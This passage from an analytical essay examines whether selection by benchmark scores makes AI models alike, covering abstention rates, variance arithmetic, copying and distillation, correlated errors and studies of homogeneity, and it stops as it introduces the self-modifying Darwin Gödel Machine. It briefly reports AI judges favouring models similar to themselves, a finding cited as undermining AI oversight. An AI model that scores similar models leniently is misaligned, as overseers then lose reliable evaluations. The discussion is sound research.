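If accuracy-only marking had driven models to the boundary, they would all decline close to 0% of questions. In 2025 some did, but others declined more. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested models four times each on 39 obscure factual questions. DeepSeek-V3-0324 declined 2.6% of them, which is one question in 39, and the later DeepSeek-V3.1 declined none. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus also declined 2.6%, although it got 69.9% wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 14.7% when it reasoned before answering and 7.7% when it did not. With so few questions, only the larger gaps are informative.

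AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, is much bigger, with 6,000 questions in its first version. Jackson and colleagues tell each model to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong. They report accuracy and what they call the hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. These two figures show how often a model declined, apart from a few partly correct answers. The table combines their results with those in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

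| Model | Results from | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Nov 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Grok 4 | Nov 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| GPT-5 (high) | Nov 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Sept 2026 | 50% | 8% | 42% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Sept 2026 | 62% | 20% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sept 2026 | 63% | 19% | 18% |

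These rates do not cluster at zero in either year. The models leaned toward guessing at first, with 35 of the 36 that Jackson and colleagues tested attempting at least 65% of the questions despite the instruction to hold back.

A test from October 2026 shows an even wider range. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and let them decline to answer. On questions where the correct answer was among the options, OpenAI's models had both the lowest and the highest rates of declining. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never declined, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol declined 0.2% of the time, and ChatGPT Astra declined 63.0% of the time. The Gemini models declined 6.0% to 6.4% of the time, and the Claude models 36.1% to 48.5%.

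A model that declines more often is not necessarily better at recognising when it should. When the researchers replaced the correct answer with another wrong one, so that every option was false, the models declined only 5 percentage points more often on average. After correction for multiple comparisons, the increase was statistically significant for just two of the eight models. Much of the variation in how often models decline seems to come from their general readiness to answer, and less from what each model knows about the question.

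### After the marking changed

Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 and added it to its headline index in January 2026. The index currently gives the test's accuracy score a weight of 10% and its score for avoiding false answers a weight of 5%. This weighting discourages guessing overall, because the hallucination rate counts only the questions a model failed to get right.

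Take GPT-6 Astra's figures from the table and imagine a test of 100 questions. One more correct answer adds 0.10 points to the index through accuracy. It also takes away about 0.07, since the same 19 wrong answers now make up a larger share of the questions not answered correctly. One more wrong answer costs about 0.14. If the index simply adds the two rates with these weights, an extra answer pays only when it is at least 81% likely to be right. That is a stricter threshold than the 50% in the test's own net score, which is correct answers minus wrong ones. (The other eight benchmarks make up 85% of the index, and a model can decline on the one test whose instructions recommend it while still guessing on the rest.)

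OpenAI's leading models became more cautious. Of the questions it did not get fully right, GPT-5 declined to answer or was partly correct on 19%, compared with 49% for GPT-6 Astra. Google went further with Gemini 4 Argon, which had a hallucination rate of 15%, and accepted slightly lower accuracy than its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (50% against 55%). The selection model would predict a shift away from zero after the marking changed.

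The timing alone doesn't show that the marking was responsible. Claude 4.5 Haiku already had a hallucination rate of only 26% when the test appeared, and customers who dislike false answers give developers a reason to train for caution even without a benchmark. Not all leading models became more cautious, either. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which has a revised set of questions, Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 has a net score of 46 and the highest accuracy, 68%, which together imply a hallucination rate of about 69%. Carbon declines to answer roughly 37% of the questions, and Fable 5.1 roughly 10%.

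Training experiments give better evidence of cause, because the researchers control the marking. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained versions of a model with different penalties for wrong answers and found that higher penalties led to more declining. On difficult mathematics problems, the version with a penalty of 10 declined about a third. A version trained without a penalty got 75.2% of those same problems right. That accuracy is too low when the penalty is 10, because an answer then has to be 91% likely to be right to gain points on average. Answering them all at 75.2% accuracy would have lost about 1.7 points per problem.

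*AbstentionBench* (2025) reports a change in the opposite direction. It tests models on questions they should not answer as posed, for example because information is missing, and found that training models to reason made them more accurate but worse at declining. Changing the marking doesn't always have a reliable effect. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning, with a score that penalised mistakes and allowed declining, and found no consistent gains. A separate component that learned to check the model's answers worked better. On one set of trivia questions, it raised the share answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%.

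Accuracy-only marking may also have been too weak to collapse the variance. GPT-6 Astra declined at most 18% of the questions. Guessing at all of those and getting one in ten right would have raised its accuracy by less than 2 points, while the gap in accuracy between Astra and Gemini 4 Argon is 13 points. Choosing by accuracy therefore mostly selects for knowledge, and a model that declines some questions can easily score higher than one that always guesses if it has more knowledge. Multiple-choice tests reward guessing more, as in the five-model example.

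### Behaviours that go along with the score

Most behaviours do not earn points directly. Longer answers, for instance, might be more common among high-scoring models without being the reason for their scores. If the relation is linear, a behaviour $b$ consists of a part that follows the score $S$ and a remainder $e$ that is independent of it:

$$b = a + \beta S + e, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(b) = \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(S) + \mathrm{Var}(e).$$

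The first term on the right makes up a fraction $\rho^2$ of the total, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the behaviour and the score (the $r$ of truncation selection). If selection continues until all models have the same score, only the second term remains, and the behaviour keeps a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of its variance.

If a behaviour's correlation with the score is 0.5, selection can remove at most 25% of the behaviour's variance. At 0.9, it can remove up to 81%. If the standard deviation of answer length starts at 100 words, it will still be at least 87 words in the first case and 44 in the second. A good deal of variety can therefore remain even when the correlation is one that most researchers would call strong.

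Selection shifts the average of a behaviour much more easily than it narrows the spread. If selection raises scores by three standard deviations, the average of a behaviour that has a correlation of 0.5 with the score moves by one and a half. Answers would become 150 words longer on average, while the differences between models would shrink by at most 13%. Someone who noticed that every model had become more long-winded might mistake this shift for homogenisation.

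The same rule applies to the parts of a composite score. Suppose an index averages nine equally weighted benchmarks that are uncorrelated and equally variable. Each benchmark then has a correlation of one third with the index. If all models had the same index score, results on each benchmark would lose only a ninth of their variance, and the models could still have quite different strengths. Scores on real benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, so the loss would be larger. Still, the imperfect correlation between each benchmark and the index helps to explain how Claude Opus 5.5 could lead the Intelligence Index while coming top on only three of its nine benchmarks.

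Nobody knows $\rho$ for most behaviours of interest. Jackson and colleagues found that models with high scores on an earlier version of the Intelligence Index did not reliably have low hallucination rates. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b had strong index scores but often gave false answers, whereas the older Llama 3.1 405B did well on AA-Omniscience. Jackson and colleagues give no correlation coefficient, but the pattern suggests that selecting by the index of that time would have preserved most of the variety in how models guess. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, notes that developers of leading models rarely publish results on responsible AI benchmarks, and that the standardised data needed to track fairness, privacy and explainability over time does not exist.

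Even the sign of a correlation can depend on how people measure the behaviour. In *AbstentionBench*, models that were more accurate on mathematics problems were also better at declining ones with missing information. On questions about events after a model's training data ended, more accurate models were worse at declining to answer. The *AI Index Report* describes similar conflicts between goals, such as gains in safety that reduce accuracy.

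Selection by score also weakens the correlation between the score and a behaviour among the selected models. If the two have a correlation of 0.5 across all models and are normally distributed, the correlation among the top tenth by score is only about 0.23, because those models' scores differ little. Researchers who study only the leading models may therefore find hardly any relation between a behaviour and the score, even if selection has shifted that behaviour greatly.

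The rule also fails when the relation between score and behaviour is curved. If answers were longest among models in the middle of the ranking and equally short at both ends, the correlation between length and score could be zero. Making all scores equal would still remove any variety in length that came from differences in score.

### Behaviours that the score ignores

When a behaviour is unrelated to the score, $\rho$ is zero and selection does not reduce the behaviour's variance. If new variation keeps arising in the population, that variance can even grow. Henriques, Ito and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of evolving phenotype distributions on evolutionary diversification*, found such growth in simulations of a population with two traits.

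Each individual in the simulations has two traits, which are the amounts it contributes to each of two shared goods. Individuals give up some payoff to contribute, but they also benefit from their partners' contributions. The population starts away from a balance point, and selection moves it there. Individuals who contribute unusually much or unusually little then do better than those in between, and the population splits into groups. The two goods are interchangeable, so the payoffs at the balance point do not favour a split in any particular direction.

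The researchers simulated this in three ways. The first version followed 10,000 individuals whose offspring differed slightly from their parents. The second calculated how the whole distribution of traits changed, without chance events. The third represented the population as one or a few types, with no variation around them. In the first two versions, the population usually split at right angles to the direction it had come from. In the third, splits in all directions were equally common across 8,500 runs.

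The difference between the versions suggested that the population's spread was the cause, and measurements confirmed that the spread had changed shape on the way to the balance point. When selection favours larger contributions to both goods equally, individuals who contribute little in total do badly and disappear. Two individuals with the same total do about equally well even if they divide it differently between the goods, so mutation and chance spread the population along the line of equal totals. To test whether the spread determined the direction of the split, the researchers placed populations directly at the balance point, some stretched along one diagonal and some along the other. The splits mostly followed the longer axis.

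A standard formula that Henriques and colleagues use gives the size of the effect. For normally distributed traits, the change in the variances and covariances (collected in a matrix $G$) during one round of selection is

$$\Delta G = G\,(\gamma - DD^{T})\,G.$$

$D$ contains the slopes of success along each trait and $\gamma$ contains the curvature. If success rises linearly with the first trait only, with slope $g$ relative to average success, the variance $V$ of that trait falls by $g^2V^2$ in each round. The variance of the other trait does not change.

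Let both traits start with a variance of 0.01, let mutation add 0.0001 to each per round, and set $g=1$. Selection removes 0.0001 per round from the first trait, as much as mutation adds, so its variance stays at 0.01. Selection removes nothing from the second trait, so after 1,000 rounds its variance is 0.11, eleven times that of the first.

AI models with nearly equal scores can differ in behaviour, just as individuals with equal totals can. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon had net scores of 43, 42 and 42 on the first version of AA-Omniscience. Per hundred questions, Astra and Sol got about 12 or 13 more right than Argon and about 12 more wrong, and these differences roughly cancel in the net score. Someone who chose strictly by net score would have almost no reason to prefer one of the three, so their very different rates of declining to answer could persist, even though the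 score counts both correct and wrong answers.

### When copying carries everything along

Selection preserves variety in an unscored behaviour only if enough different models survive. If everyone copies the top-scoring model, its unscored behaviours spread too.

Ten hypothetical models differ in how often they end a reply with a question, with rates of 5%, 15%, and so on up to 95%. The variance of these rates is 0.0825. The habit earns no points on the benchmark and is unrelated to anything that does. The model with the highest score happens to have a rate of 35%.

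If the other nine developers catch up by improving their own models, all ten models eventually have the same score, but their habits stay as they were, and the variance in how often they end replies with a question is still 0.0825. If the nine instead start from copies of the winner's weights, all ten models end 35% of their replies with a question, and the variance is zero even though no marker gave points for the habit.

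The winner leaves ten copies and the others none, so the covariance between success and the habit in the Price equation is −0.15, and the average rate falls from 50% to 35%. Had the model at 95% won, the average would have risen by 45 points. These shifts cancel out over all possible winners because the behaviour is unrelated to the score, but the variance falls to zero whichever model wins.

A few survivors are enough to avoid this. If two of the ten models each leave five copies, the habit keeps 56% of its variance on average, and if five models survive, it keeps 89%. Unscored behaviours lose variety mainly when one ancestor dominates, and much less because selection is strict.

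Biologists call this effect hitchhiking, since a neutral gene variant can become common by being near a favourable one. In sexual species such as maize, reshuffling separates most genes over the generations, so only close neighbours are inherited together for long. Copying a model's weights involves no reshuffling, so the copy at first keeps all of the model's behaviours.

Distillation copies less completely. Suppose each of the nine developers trains on the winner's outputs and moves a third of the way to the winner's habit, roughly as far as the small model in Yang and colleagues' experiment moved toward Claude. All differences then shrink to two thirds, and the variance falls to four ninths, or 44%, of its original value. After a second round of copying from the same winner, it would be 20% of the original.

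Copies can drift apart again as their new owners change them. But if developers keep returning to a single parent, each round erases the differences that have built up since the last one. Even if each new model's parent is picked independently at random, a population of ten retains little variety. With mutation of 0.0001 per round, as in the example above, the variance of an unscored trait would settle at around 0.0009 rather than rise to 0.11. The growth of variance in unscored traits therefore requires either a large population or separate lineages that no one replaces.

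### A test for AI models

Independent development and copying lead to different predictions for behaviours that nobody scores.

| | Behaviour that the score rewards | Behaviour unrelated to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent developers | Variance falls | Variance stays or grows |
| Models copied from one winner | Variance falls | Variance falls too |

To run the test, researchers would measure at least one behaviour of each kind in the same models on at least two dates, and separate the models by origin. Artificial Analysis's AA-PersonalityBench is a possible source of unscored behaviours. It covers 30 personality traits and 21 features of how models communicate, and is not part of the Intelligence Index. For behaviours that correlate with the score, the expected loss is a fraction $\rho^2$ of the variance, where $\rho$ is the correlation at the earlier date among all the models then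 competing.

If variance in an unscored behaviour fell among supposedly independent developers, that would count against selection by score as the explanation. Undisclosed copying, common training data or shared tastes among developers could explain it instead. If variance fell only in scored behaviours, the result would fit selection, but developers training for the same benchmark would also produce it. Copied lineages are harder to use as evidence because their owners may retrain them for different purposes. *Honesty over Accuracy* shows how quickly retraining can change behaviour. Its versions differed only in the penalty during training, yet they came to decline to answer at very different rates.

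The figures on declining cover only the left-hand column of the table. Independent developers have not converged on a common rate of declining, even though benchmarks have rewarded or penalised guesses for years. That is some evidence against strong selection by any one score, but the marking was inconsistent, and under a penalty the best rate depends on what each model knows. The rates for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra (0.0%) and ChatGPT Astra (63.0%) would be a striking exception to the lower row if one model descended from the other, but sharing a developer does not establish that.

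## How alike AI models are, and why

Researchers have compared AI models on many traits besides how often they decline to answer, including their mistakes, their ideas and the layout of their replies. Several conclude that models are strikingly alike, though some of the likeness they found comes from how they measured it.

### Agreement that comes with skill

Suppose two models answer four-option questions, and each makes its mistakes independently of the other. If both have an accuracy of 60%, they are both right on 36% of the questions and both wrong on 16%. When both are wrong, they pick the same wrong option a third of the time. In total they agree on about 41% of the questions. At an accuracy of 90%, the same sum gives 81%:

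$$0.6^2 + \frac{0.4^2}{3} \approx 0.41, \qquad 0.9^2 + \frac{0.1^2}{3} \approx 0.81.$$

So better models agree more often even if they have nothing in common but skill. Researchers first noticed this agreement in image classifiers. In 2019 Horia Mania and colleagues found that the classifiers made more similar predictions than their accuracies alone would produce.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjust for skill by comparing the observed agreement between two models, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with the agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ of two independent models that are equally accurate:

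$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

This chance-adjusted agreement is 0 if the models agree only as often as independent models would, and 1 if they always agree. Two models with 60% accuracy that agree on 70% of the questions score 0.49. Two models with 90% accuracy that agree on 85% score only 0.20, although they agree more often.

Goel and colleagues calculate agreement from the probabilities that each model gives to the options, not from its final picks, so a model that is 51% sure of one option and a model that is 49% sure of it count as nearly alike. However, this makes the measure depend on confidence. If two identical models always put 70% on a favourite option and 10% on each of the other three, and the favourite is right 70% of the time, they score only 0.26. They would score 1 if they put all their probability on the same favourites. Training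 that makes models more confident can therefore raise this measure without changing any answers. Goel and colleagues found consistent trends with several other measures, so confidence probably does not account for their main results.

### Shared mistakes

The main comparison used 130 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. The models were sorted into five groups by accuracy, and each was compared only with models from other developers in the same group. Chance-adjusted agreement rose strongly with accuracy on both sets of questions. Leaving out pairs from the same developer removes the most obvious effects of copying, but not the effects of undisclosed distillation between companies.

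Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, where 71 models had answered 14,042 four-option questions, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

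The researchers then used regression to find which pairs of models agree most. On HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions both got wrong. This rose to about 74% if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, accuracy mattered less, a shared company added 7 points and a shared base architecture added 8. Models of similar size also agreed more.

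Random picking is a low baseline, though, because wrong options are seldom equally plausible. If one wrong option attracts 70% of all wrong answers and the other two attract 15% each, two models that err independently will choose the same option 54% of the time when both are wrong. A faulty answer key would have a similar effect, since two models that both gave the true answer would be counted as sharing an error. Both problems could get worse as models improve, because the questions that good models still miss may be the misleading ones. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which is evidence against difficulty as the explanation but doesn't rule out misleading questions, since these need not be hard.

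The outcome itself can also create a correlation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes, and reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors. An error here is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The same outcome enters both models' errors, so even unrelated forecasters would appear to go wrong together. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters choose probabilities independently of each other and of the outcome, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Their errors then have a correlation of

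$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.0625} = 0.8.$$

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions, and found that the models' errors were correlated. That result has the same weakness, because for each pairing of résumé and job description, they calculated the errors by subtracting the same human rating from every model's rating.

A model can also score higher because it resembles the model judging it. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Across all models, judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.84 with similarity to the judge. Much of that correlation reflects skill, but after the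 researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained for every judge.

Some public leaderboards use AI judges. A developer who selects models by their scores on such a leaderboard also selects, to some extent, for similarity to the judge. The payoff then resembles the hump-shaped payoffs of earlier sections, with its peak at the judge's own behaviour, and selection would make models more alike even in behaviours that nobody meant to reward.

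### Prompts without a right answer

A correct answer gives every developer the same target. Open-ended prompts have no such target, and models are often alike there too.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts from real conversations and collected 50 replies to each prompt from each model. They compared the replies using embeddings, lists of numbers that are more similar for texts about similar things. The average similarity between two models' replies to the same prompt ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Randomly paired replies, mostly to different prompts, scored 0.1 to 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several identical phrases when describing a line of phone cases, and two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a social media page.

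Replies to the same prompt share a topic and a format, however, so they will score well above 0.2 whoever writes them. For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, picked out pairs of replies in the original data that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as metaphors comparing time to a river and to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, a level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of sameness. Replies in the original study exceeded that level two to three times as often, so the shared prompt does not explain all of the similarity. But the original figure comes from pairs of replies by the same model, so part of the remaining similarity is repetition within models.

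Schaeffer and colleagues do not deny that models favour the same ideas. In the original data, 90.2% of the metaphors about time compared it to a river. People have made that comparison since antiquity, so judging whether 90.2% is unusually high requires human answers to the same prompt. The researchers tried to collect some but suspected that most of the submissions came from AI models.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids embeddings and includes a human comparison, but its prompts are much simpler. Parikh asked 105 models to name a tree, a tool, a fruit and so on in one word, using 96 prompts asked eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, and hammer 95% of those for tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the responses. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

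For 20 of the categories, older surveys recorded the first example people gave. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of people, but it made up only 3 of the models' 828 answers. The two tasks differed, because the people were American students from around 2004 listing as many examples as they could. A more mixed group of people would probably have given more varied answers, widening the gap.

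Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, compared models with people who highlighted passages in online documents for their own purposes, not as an assigned task. The highlights came from a website that the researchers' company operates. The researchers had 18 models rank the sentences of 120 of these documents by importance, then checked the models' top fifth against the readers' highlights. Both people and models favour sentences in certain positions and of certain lengths, so the researchers subtracted the overlap that these habits alone would produce.

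| Pair | Overlap | Expected from position and length | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 29.2% | 25.2% | 4.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 62.3% | 42.0% | 20.3 points |

That pair of models is unusually close. The median excess over all 153 pairs was 9.3 points, and pairs of small models reached only 4.1, about the same as two readers. The procedure also favours the models, because their choices are the top of a ranking, whereas a reader who marked too many sentences had some removed at random. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe trimmed the models' choices in the same way, the excess for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 fell from 20.3 points to 12.2. The models were also all given the same instruction, while the readers were not, and no adjustment can correct for that difference.

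### Where models still differ

Embeddings capture little of how a reply looks. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 recent models using 25 measures, from vocabulary to the use of headings. They scaled each measure so that 1 means replies from different models differ no more than repeated replies from one model, and 0 means they differ as much as randomly paired replies. Embedding similarity scored highest, at 0.91, while headings (0.24), opening phrases (0.12) and closing phrases (0.10) scored lowest. So two models may well make the same points but start and finish their replies in recognisably different ways.

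The embedding figures allow the same kind of split into variation between and within models that an earlier section made for guessing rates. Embedding distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, and for embeddings scaled to length 1 it satisfies

$$D_{\text{different models}} = D_{\text{same model}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{\lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert^2},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average embedding of model $i$'s replies to a prompt and the bar denotes an average over pairs of models. For the 18 models, Qiu and colleagues report distances of 0.176 between models and 0.101 within them. The difference, 0.075, is the part that comes from the models' typical replies being unlike each other. Even on the measure that makes models look most alike, then, about 43% of the distance between two models' replies lies between the models.

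Benchmark results also show a lasting difference between models. Research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, separates the scores of many models into independent components in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. One large component represents general capability. Models that score high on the second, nicknamed after the Claude models, are good at tasks that require an AI to act as an agent but poor at vision and mathematics. This second component is only borderline significant when compared with random data, but it agrees with the different strengths that Ho and colleagues saw in Claude and Gemini models on coding and image tasks.

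In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and its overall capability index, with correlations ranging from 0.46 to 0.96. Under the rule for behaviours correlated with a score, making all models equal on the index would leave 19% of the variance on a benchmark with the median correlation and 79% on the benchmark with the weakest. The remaining share is probably larger among current models, because the correlations come from models of very different ages. Newer models tend to do better on everything, which makes benchmarks look more closely related than they would among models from the same year.

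### Following one measure across releases

All of these comparisons show how alike models are at one point in time, but variance collapse is a claim about change over time. Four research teams have now compared models from different years on the same measure.

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. They grouped the models into nine successive periods and measured embedding distances between models from different providers within each period. On a creativity test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the prompts used by Jiang and colleagues, it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that no single model drove the trend, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times, varying which model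 represented each provider, and the distance fell every time.

Neither decline proves that the providers' models have moved closer together. Patel and colleagues collected one reply per model and prompt, so they could measure only the total on the left side of the equation above. If every model became more repetitive, the distance within models would shrink and the total would fall, even if the models' typical replies stayed as far apart as before.

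Qiu and colleagues measured both distances using one open-weight model per year, from 2024 to 2026, from each of five families (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite). The models became more repetitive. The distance between replies from the same model changed significantly on 22 measures and fell on 17 of them. But the distance between models changed significantly on 21 measures and rose on 14 of them.

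| Measure | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Paragraph density | −22.3% |
| Embedding of the whole reply | −10.0% |
| Sentence-by-sentence content | +9.6% |
| Length | +31.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Opening phrases | +85.1% |
| Closing phrases | +169.0% |

Whole-reply embeddings, the kind of measure Patel and colleagues used, suggest convergence here too, but comparing the same replies sentence by sentence suggests divergence. Qiu and colleagues asked people to rate how similar pairs of replies were in meaning. The ratings correlated at 0.61 with the sentence-level measure and 0.42 with the embedding, so the sentence-level result deserves at least as much trust. But five families give only ten pairs of models a year, and all the models are fairly small and open-weight. The significance tests account for the choice of prompts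 but not the choice of families, so another five families might have given a different result.

Parikh tracked how one-word answers changed within model families, using surprisal, which rises by one bit each time a model's answers become half as likely among all the other models' answers. Surprisal fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 2.11 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.13 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, so the newer models gave more common answers. It also fell in the Grok and Qwen families. Among Claude models, it fell from 2.29 for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, the lowest of all 105 models, but was 1.98 for the later Sonnet 5.5.

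Across six major developers, the correlation between release order and surprisal was −0.27, which was barely statistically significant. It weakened to −0.12, well within the range of chance, when Parikh compared small models only with small ones and large models only with large ones. A flagship and a cheaper model from the same lineage can differ as much as two generations do, so a trend may depend on which model is chosen to represent each year.

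The comparison with readers has a similar problem. The median excess agreement was 5.6 points for pairs of models from 2024 and 17.8 for pairs from 2026. But the 2024 group had no leading models and was mostly open-weight, whereas half of the 2026 group were leading models and all but one were closed. Nakayashiki and Watanabe later tested four newer OpenAI models, released within a few months of one another, and found no steady rise in their agreement with GPT-5.4.

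Research that follows a measure across releases does not show a general collapse in variety. Models' replies have grown more alike in overall content and use of lists, but less alike in vocabulary, length, and how they begin and end. Nobody has yet compared these trends with the strength of selection by score, or followed scored and unscored behaviours together, as the test at the end of the previous section requires.

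### Selection by score and its rivals

Selection by score is one possible explanation for why AI models are alike. The main others are shared training data, similar methods, preference training (which rewards a model for replies that people or other models prefer) and copying. Comparisons of finished models can rule out some of these explanations, but no study rules out all of them.

| Study | What it controls for | What it leaves open |
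|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Accuracy; only compares different developers | Shared data, undisclosed copying |
| Kim and colleagues | Accuracy and company; on one leaderboard, also architecture and size | Shared data, copying between companies |
| Jiang and colleagues | Prompts and sampling settings | All of the causes |
| Nakayashiki and Watanabe | Position and length of sentences; also compares pairs from different countries and vendors | Shared data, and age as distinct from size and openness |
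| Patel and colleagues | Number of models per provider; only compares different providers | Shared data, copying, repetition within models |
| Qiu and colleagues | Prompts, sampling settings and, roughly, size | Changes in data, architecture and training |
| Parikh | Wording of prompts, presence of relatives, size class | Training data of closed models |

The best evidence on causes comes from developers who publish a version of their model after each stage of training. Parikh tested three such series, from the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 projects. Each starts with a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Parikh listed the most common answers in each category, about six on average, and checked which one each base model gave the highest probability. The overall favourite came first in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with 17% by chance. The preference for oak therefore seems to be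 present before developers train the model to hold a conversation, which suggests that it comes from the text the base model learned from. Word frequency alone doesn't explain the preference, because the favourite took 63% of answers on average, and it would have taken only about 12% if models chose among the answers in proportion to how often each word occurs in ordinary text.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example replies, came next and made the largest difference. In the biggest OLMo model, it raised the share of answers that matched the most common answer overall from 23% to 54%. Part of that increase came from the model learning to give an answer at all. Preference training and reinforcement learning then changed the figure by only a few percentage points, and in the Tülu series they moved the model slightly away from the common answers.

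Preference training seems to make the content of longer replies more alike, though it has little effect on single words. Qiu and colleagues compared models from the same two projects and found that the embedding distance between them fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference training. Preference training does not impose one style, since the models' opening phrases and use of headings became less alike by the end of training.

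Jiang and colleagues suggest how preference training could make the content of models' replies less varied. Developers often use a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a reply. Reward models' scores matched human ratings less well when people rated several replies as about equally good, and the reward models sometimes gave such replies quite different scores. Training a model to raise its score would then push it towards one of those replies for no reason users would recognise. This is selection by a score, but it happens during training, and the score is not a public benchmark.

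Copying probably accounts for some of the closest pairs. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong (about 22% of all questions). Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are related, but copying or an error in the data seems far more likely than coincidence. In the census, related models also shared rare answers more often than their general tendency to give unusual answers would predict. But copying within families does not explain why oak is the favourite across models from more than twenty developers.

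Architecture seems to matter less. Preliminary tests by Goel and colleagues suggest that switching from the usual transformer design to an alternative called Mamba may not make models much more varied.

The finding that more accurate models share more errors fits selection by score, because keeping only the top scorers leaves a group of models that make similar errors. But selection does not explain why the top scorers make similar errors, and shared data or misleading questions would produce the same pattern.

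Open-ended answers fit poorly with selection by score alone. No benchmark gives a point for oak over elm, or for comparing time to a river. If such habits merely go along with high scores, selection leaves most of their variety in place unless the correlation is very strong. Copying from a single winner could remove it, but then opening and closing phrases should have converged as well, and among the five families they moved apart. (New owners can change a phrase easily, so this is not conclusive.)

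A score could still narrow such answers indirectly, through the methods developers adopt to raise it. Of the 105 models in the census, 25 let users turn off reasoning, the step in which a model works through a problem before it replies. With reasoning on, 22 of the 25 gave more conventional answers, and their average surprisal fell from 2.10 bits to 1.54. The weights were the same in both conditions, so neither training data nor ancestry can explain the difference. If developers adopted reasoning because it raises benchmark scores, then pursuing higher scores has also made their models more likely to say "oak". That change belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation.

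## Experiments that select AI systems by score

Comparisons of finished models cannot isolate the effect of selection, because nobody can rerun the past few years of AI development under a different selection rule. Researchers can run such experiments on a small scale, with programs that copy AI agents, prompts or settings, change the copies and score them. In these experiments, the population, the copying process and the score are all known.

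Most of these experiments address the risk that the search will get stuck, rather than the loss of variety itself. Their designers want the highest possible score, and a search is stuck when changes to the best candidate stop helping although better candidates exist elsewhere. A loss of variety can cause this, but a varied population can also get stuck, and a population can lose its variety without getting stuck if it collapses onto the best possible type. A final score is therefore weak evidence about variety unless somebody also measured variety.

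### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a system that evolves coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model, which never changes, and a body of code that gives the model its tools and its way of working. (A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Here, benchmark tests take the place of proofs.) The search starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files, and then repeats four steps:

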